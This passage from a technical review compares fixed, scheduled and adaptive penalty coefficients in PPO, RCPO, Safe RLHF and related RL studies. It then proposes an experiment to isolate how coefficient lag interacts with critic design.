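- *KDRL* (2025) adds a KL penalty toward a stronger teacher model to GRPO. Lowering β steadily during training worked better than keeping it constant. This was a fixed schedule that ignored the policy's divergence, so it could not produce the feedback oscillations of an adaptive controller.

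The entropy result shows why final scores are an incomplete test, since the two runs had similar accuracy but very different stability.

### Older comparisons

When Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017, they compared fixed and adaptive penalty coefficients (β) with clipping on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, the best fixed β averaged 0.72 and the best adaptive setting 0.74, so adapting β made little difference. Clipping averaged 0.82. They varied the target divergence but not the rule for doubling β. The penalty in these experiments is never part of the critic's target.

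*KLip-PPO* (2026) suggests a reason why clipping works better than a KL penalty. For a token with advantage A and probability ratio w, the KL penalty changes the factor on the gradient from A to A + β/w, which varies smoothly with w, whereas clipping cuts the factor abruptly to zero. The KL penalty could reproduce this cutoff with a separate β for each token, but not with a single β, however well a controller adjusts it over time.

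In 2018, Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed λ values of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 on six robot tasks, with average torque limited to 25%.

| Task | RCPO's torque | RCPO's reward | Best reward with a fixed λ that met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 72.7 | 11.7 (λ = 100) |
| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 3,364.1 (λ = 0) |
| Hopper | 26.0% | 1,138.5 | 865.9 (λ = 0.1) |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | None met the limit |
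| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | −0.4 (λ = 0.1) |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,031.5 | 1,012.2 (λ = 0.1) |

RCPO narrowly missed the limit on three tasks. It usually earned more reward than the fixed values that met the limit, but the comparison included no fixed λ between 0.00001 and 0.1, so a better-tuned value might have matched it. On Walker2d, training without a penalty met the limit and earned almost six times as much reward as RCPO. The changing penalty may have led the policy to a poor solution early in training, from which it never recovered.

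In a separate grid-world test that is more relevant to the critic, Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO, whose mixed critic bootstraps, with a Lagrangian method that used observed returns. RCPO learned faster and varied less between runs. In that small task, the benefit of less noise seems to have outweighed any bias from a lagging critic. But the multiplier moved slowly, and they did not test other speeds.

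Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier, λ, with seven fixed weights on the cost, ranging from 0.01 to 100. The most extreme weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones gave a worse balance than the adaptive multiplier. They also plotted λ and the average cost during the first round, but did not show how these curves changed with the multiplier's update speed.

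If each λ had a single best policy and training always reached it, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would do as well as the adaptive method. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from the path of training, from gaps between the seven fixed weights tested, or from other differences between the methods. One such difference is that λ in Safe RLHF also changes the relative weights of the KL penalty and the supervised loss.

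Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is weaker evidence for adaptation, because Dai and colleagues also collected new preference data and trained new reward and cost models in each round. From the second round on, they added prompts from researchers who had tried to make the model misbehave.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used adaptive multipliers to keep the score from each of several reward models near the point beyond which a higher score no longer means a better response. This gave better evaluation results than ordinary PPO, but they estimated these points using the evaluation measure itself, which ordinary PPO does not use in training.

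### What the comparisons leave open

| Study | Comparison | Did the coefficient's speed vary? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues | Fixed λ and two adaptive rules | One setting per rule | Final return and cost |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Fixed and adaptive λ | No | Final safety and helpfulness |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two adaptive rules | Yes, without a numerical threshold | Curves of λ, toxicity and gibberish |
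| Chai | Fixed, scheduled and adaptive β | Only by removing a loop | Win rates |
| *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* | Fixed and adaptive entropy coefficient | No | Test scores, entropy and response length |
| *KDRL* | Fixed and scheduled β | Not under feedback | Training curves and test scores |
| Schulman and colleagues | Fixed β, adaptive β and clipping | No | Average scores |
| Tessler and colleagues | Fixed and adaptive λ | No | Learning curves, final reward and torque |
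| Dai and colleagues | Fixed and adaptive λ | No | Helpfulness and safety, with one curve of λ |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Fixed and adaptive reward weights | No | Evaluation scores |

None of these comparisons measures the critic's error or isolates coefficient lag. Other experiments come close to addressing part of the question. Stooke and colleagues varied the multiplier's speed on robot tasks. Zhou and colleagues studied the failures of language-model critics, but without a moving coefficient. Li and colleagues compared two adaptive multipliers with each other.

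### An experiment to isolate coefficient lag

A direct test would hold everything constant except the critic design, τ and the speed of the controller. All runs would start from the same checkpoint, trained at a constant β until its KL divergence settled at 6 nats. They would then continue with the same prompts, reward model and set of random seeds, in every combination of these settings:

- **Critic:** one mixed critic, or separate critics for the score and the log ratios
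- **τ for the policy's advantages:** 0.95 or 1
- **Controller gain K:** 0 (a fixed β), 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1

With five seeds, these 16 combinations require 80 runs. A smaller version with three seeds and only K = 0 and K = 0.1 would need 24. The τ for the critic's own targets should stay at 1 in every run. Responses should be about 1,000 tokens long, because the critic design would make little difference with short ones.

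To start a measurable swing, the experimenter would raise the target from 6 to 7 nats. The initial error would be 14%, which is within the controller's clipping range and about nine times the sampling noise in a batch of 1,024 responses. In the runs with a fixed β, reducing β once by about 7% should lead to the same new divergence.

The earlier linear model then predicts how much of a swing returns with the opposite sign half a cycle later. The figures assume that the policy reduces its remaining error by 2% per batch and the critic by 10%.

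| Gain K | Separate critics, or either design at τ = 1 | Mixed critic at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 32% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 135% |

Any figure above 100% means the swings grow. If coefficient lag is the cause, the difference between the critic designs should increase with K and nearly disappear at K = 0 or τ = 1. A difference that remains at τ = 1 would suggest another cause, such as the extra capacity of a second critic. Swings of the same size under both designs would suggest that the feedback between policy and coefficient causes them. A cycle lasts about 235 batches at K = 0.02, so runs of 700 batches would cover about three cycles at that gain and more at higher gains.

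Each run should train both kinds of critic on the same responses but use only one to update the policy. The same policy drift then affects both critics, so it should mostly cancel when the experimenter compares their predictions at the current β. The remaining difference directly estimates coefficient lag, without the noise of observed returns. If β is about 0.29 and rises by 1% per batch, and 6 nats of divergence remain, the mixed critic's prediction before the first token should be about 0.16 too high.

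A policy with a higher KL divergence usually earns more reward, so final scores should be compared at equal divergence, with an evaluator that was not used in training. If a run oscillates, its score should be an average over several checkpoints from a full cycle.

Another set of runs could replay the β values recorded in an oscillating run, once with each critic design. β would then no longer respond to the policy, so any systematic difference between the designs that appears at τ = 0.95 but not at τ = 1 would show how much the lag itself changes the final model.
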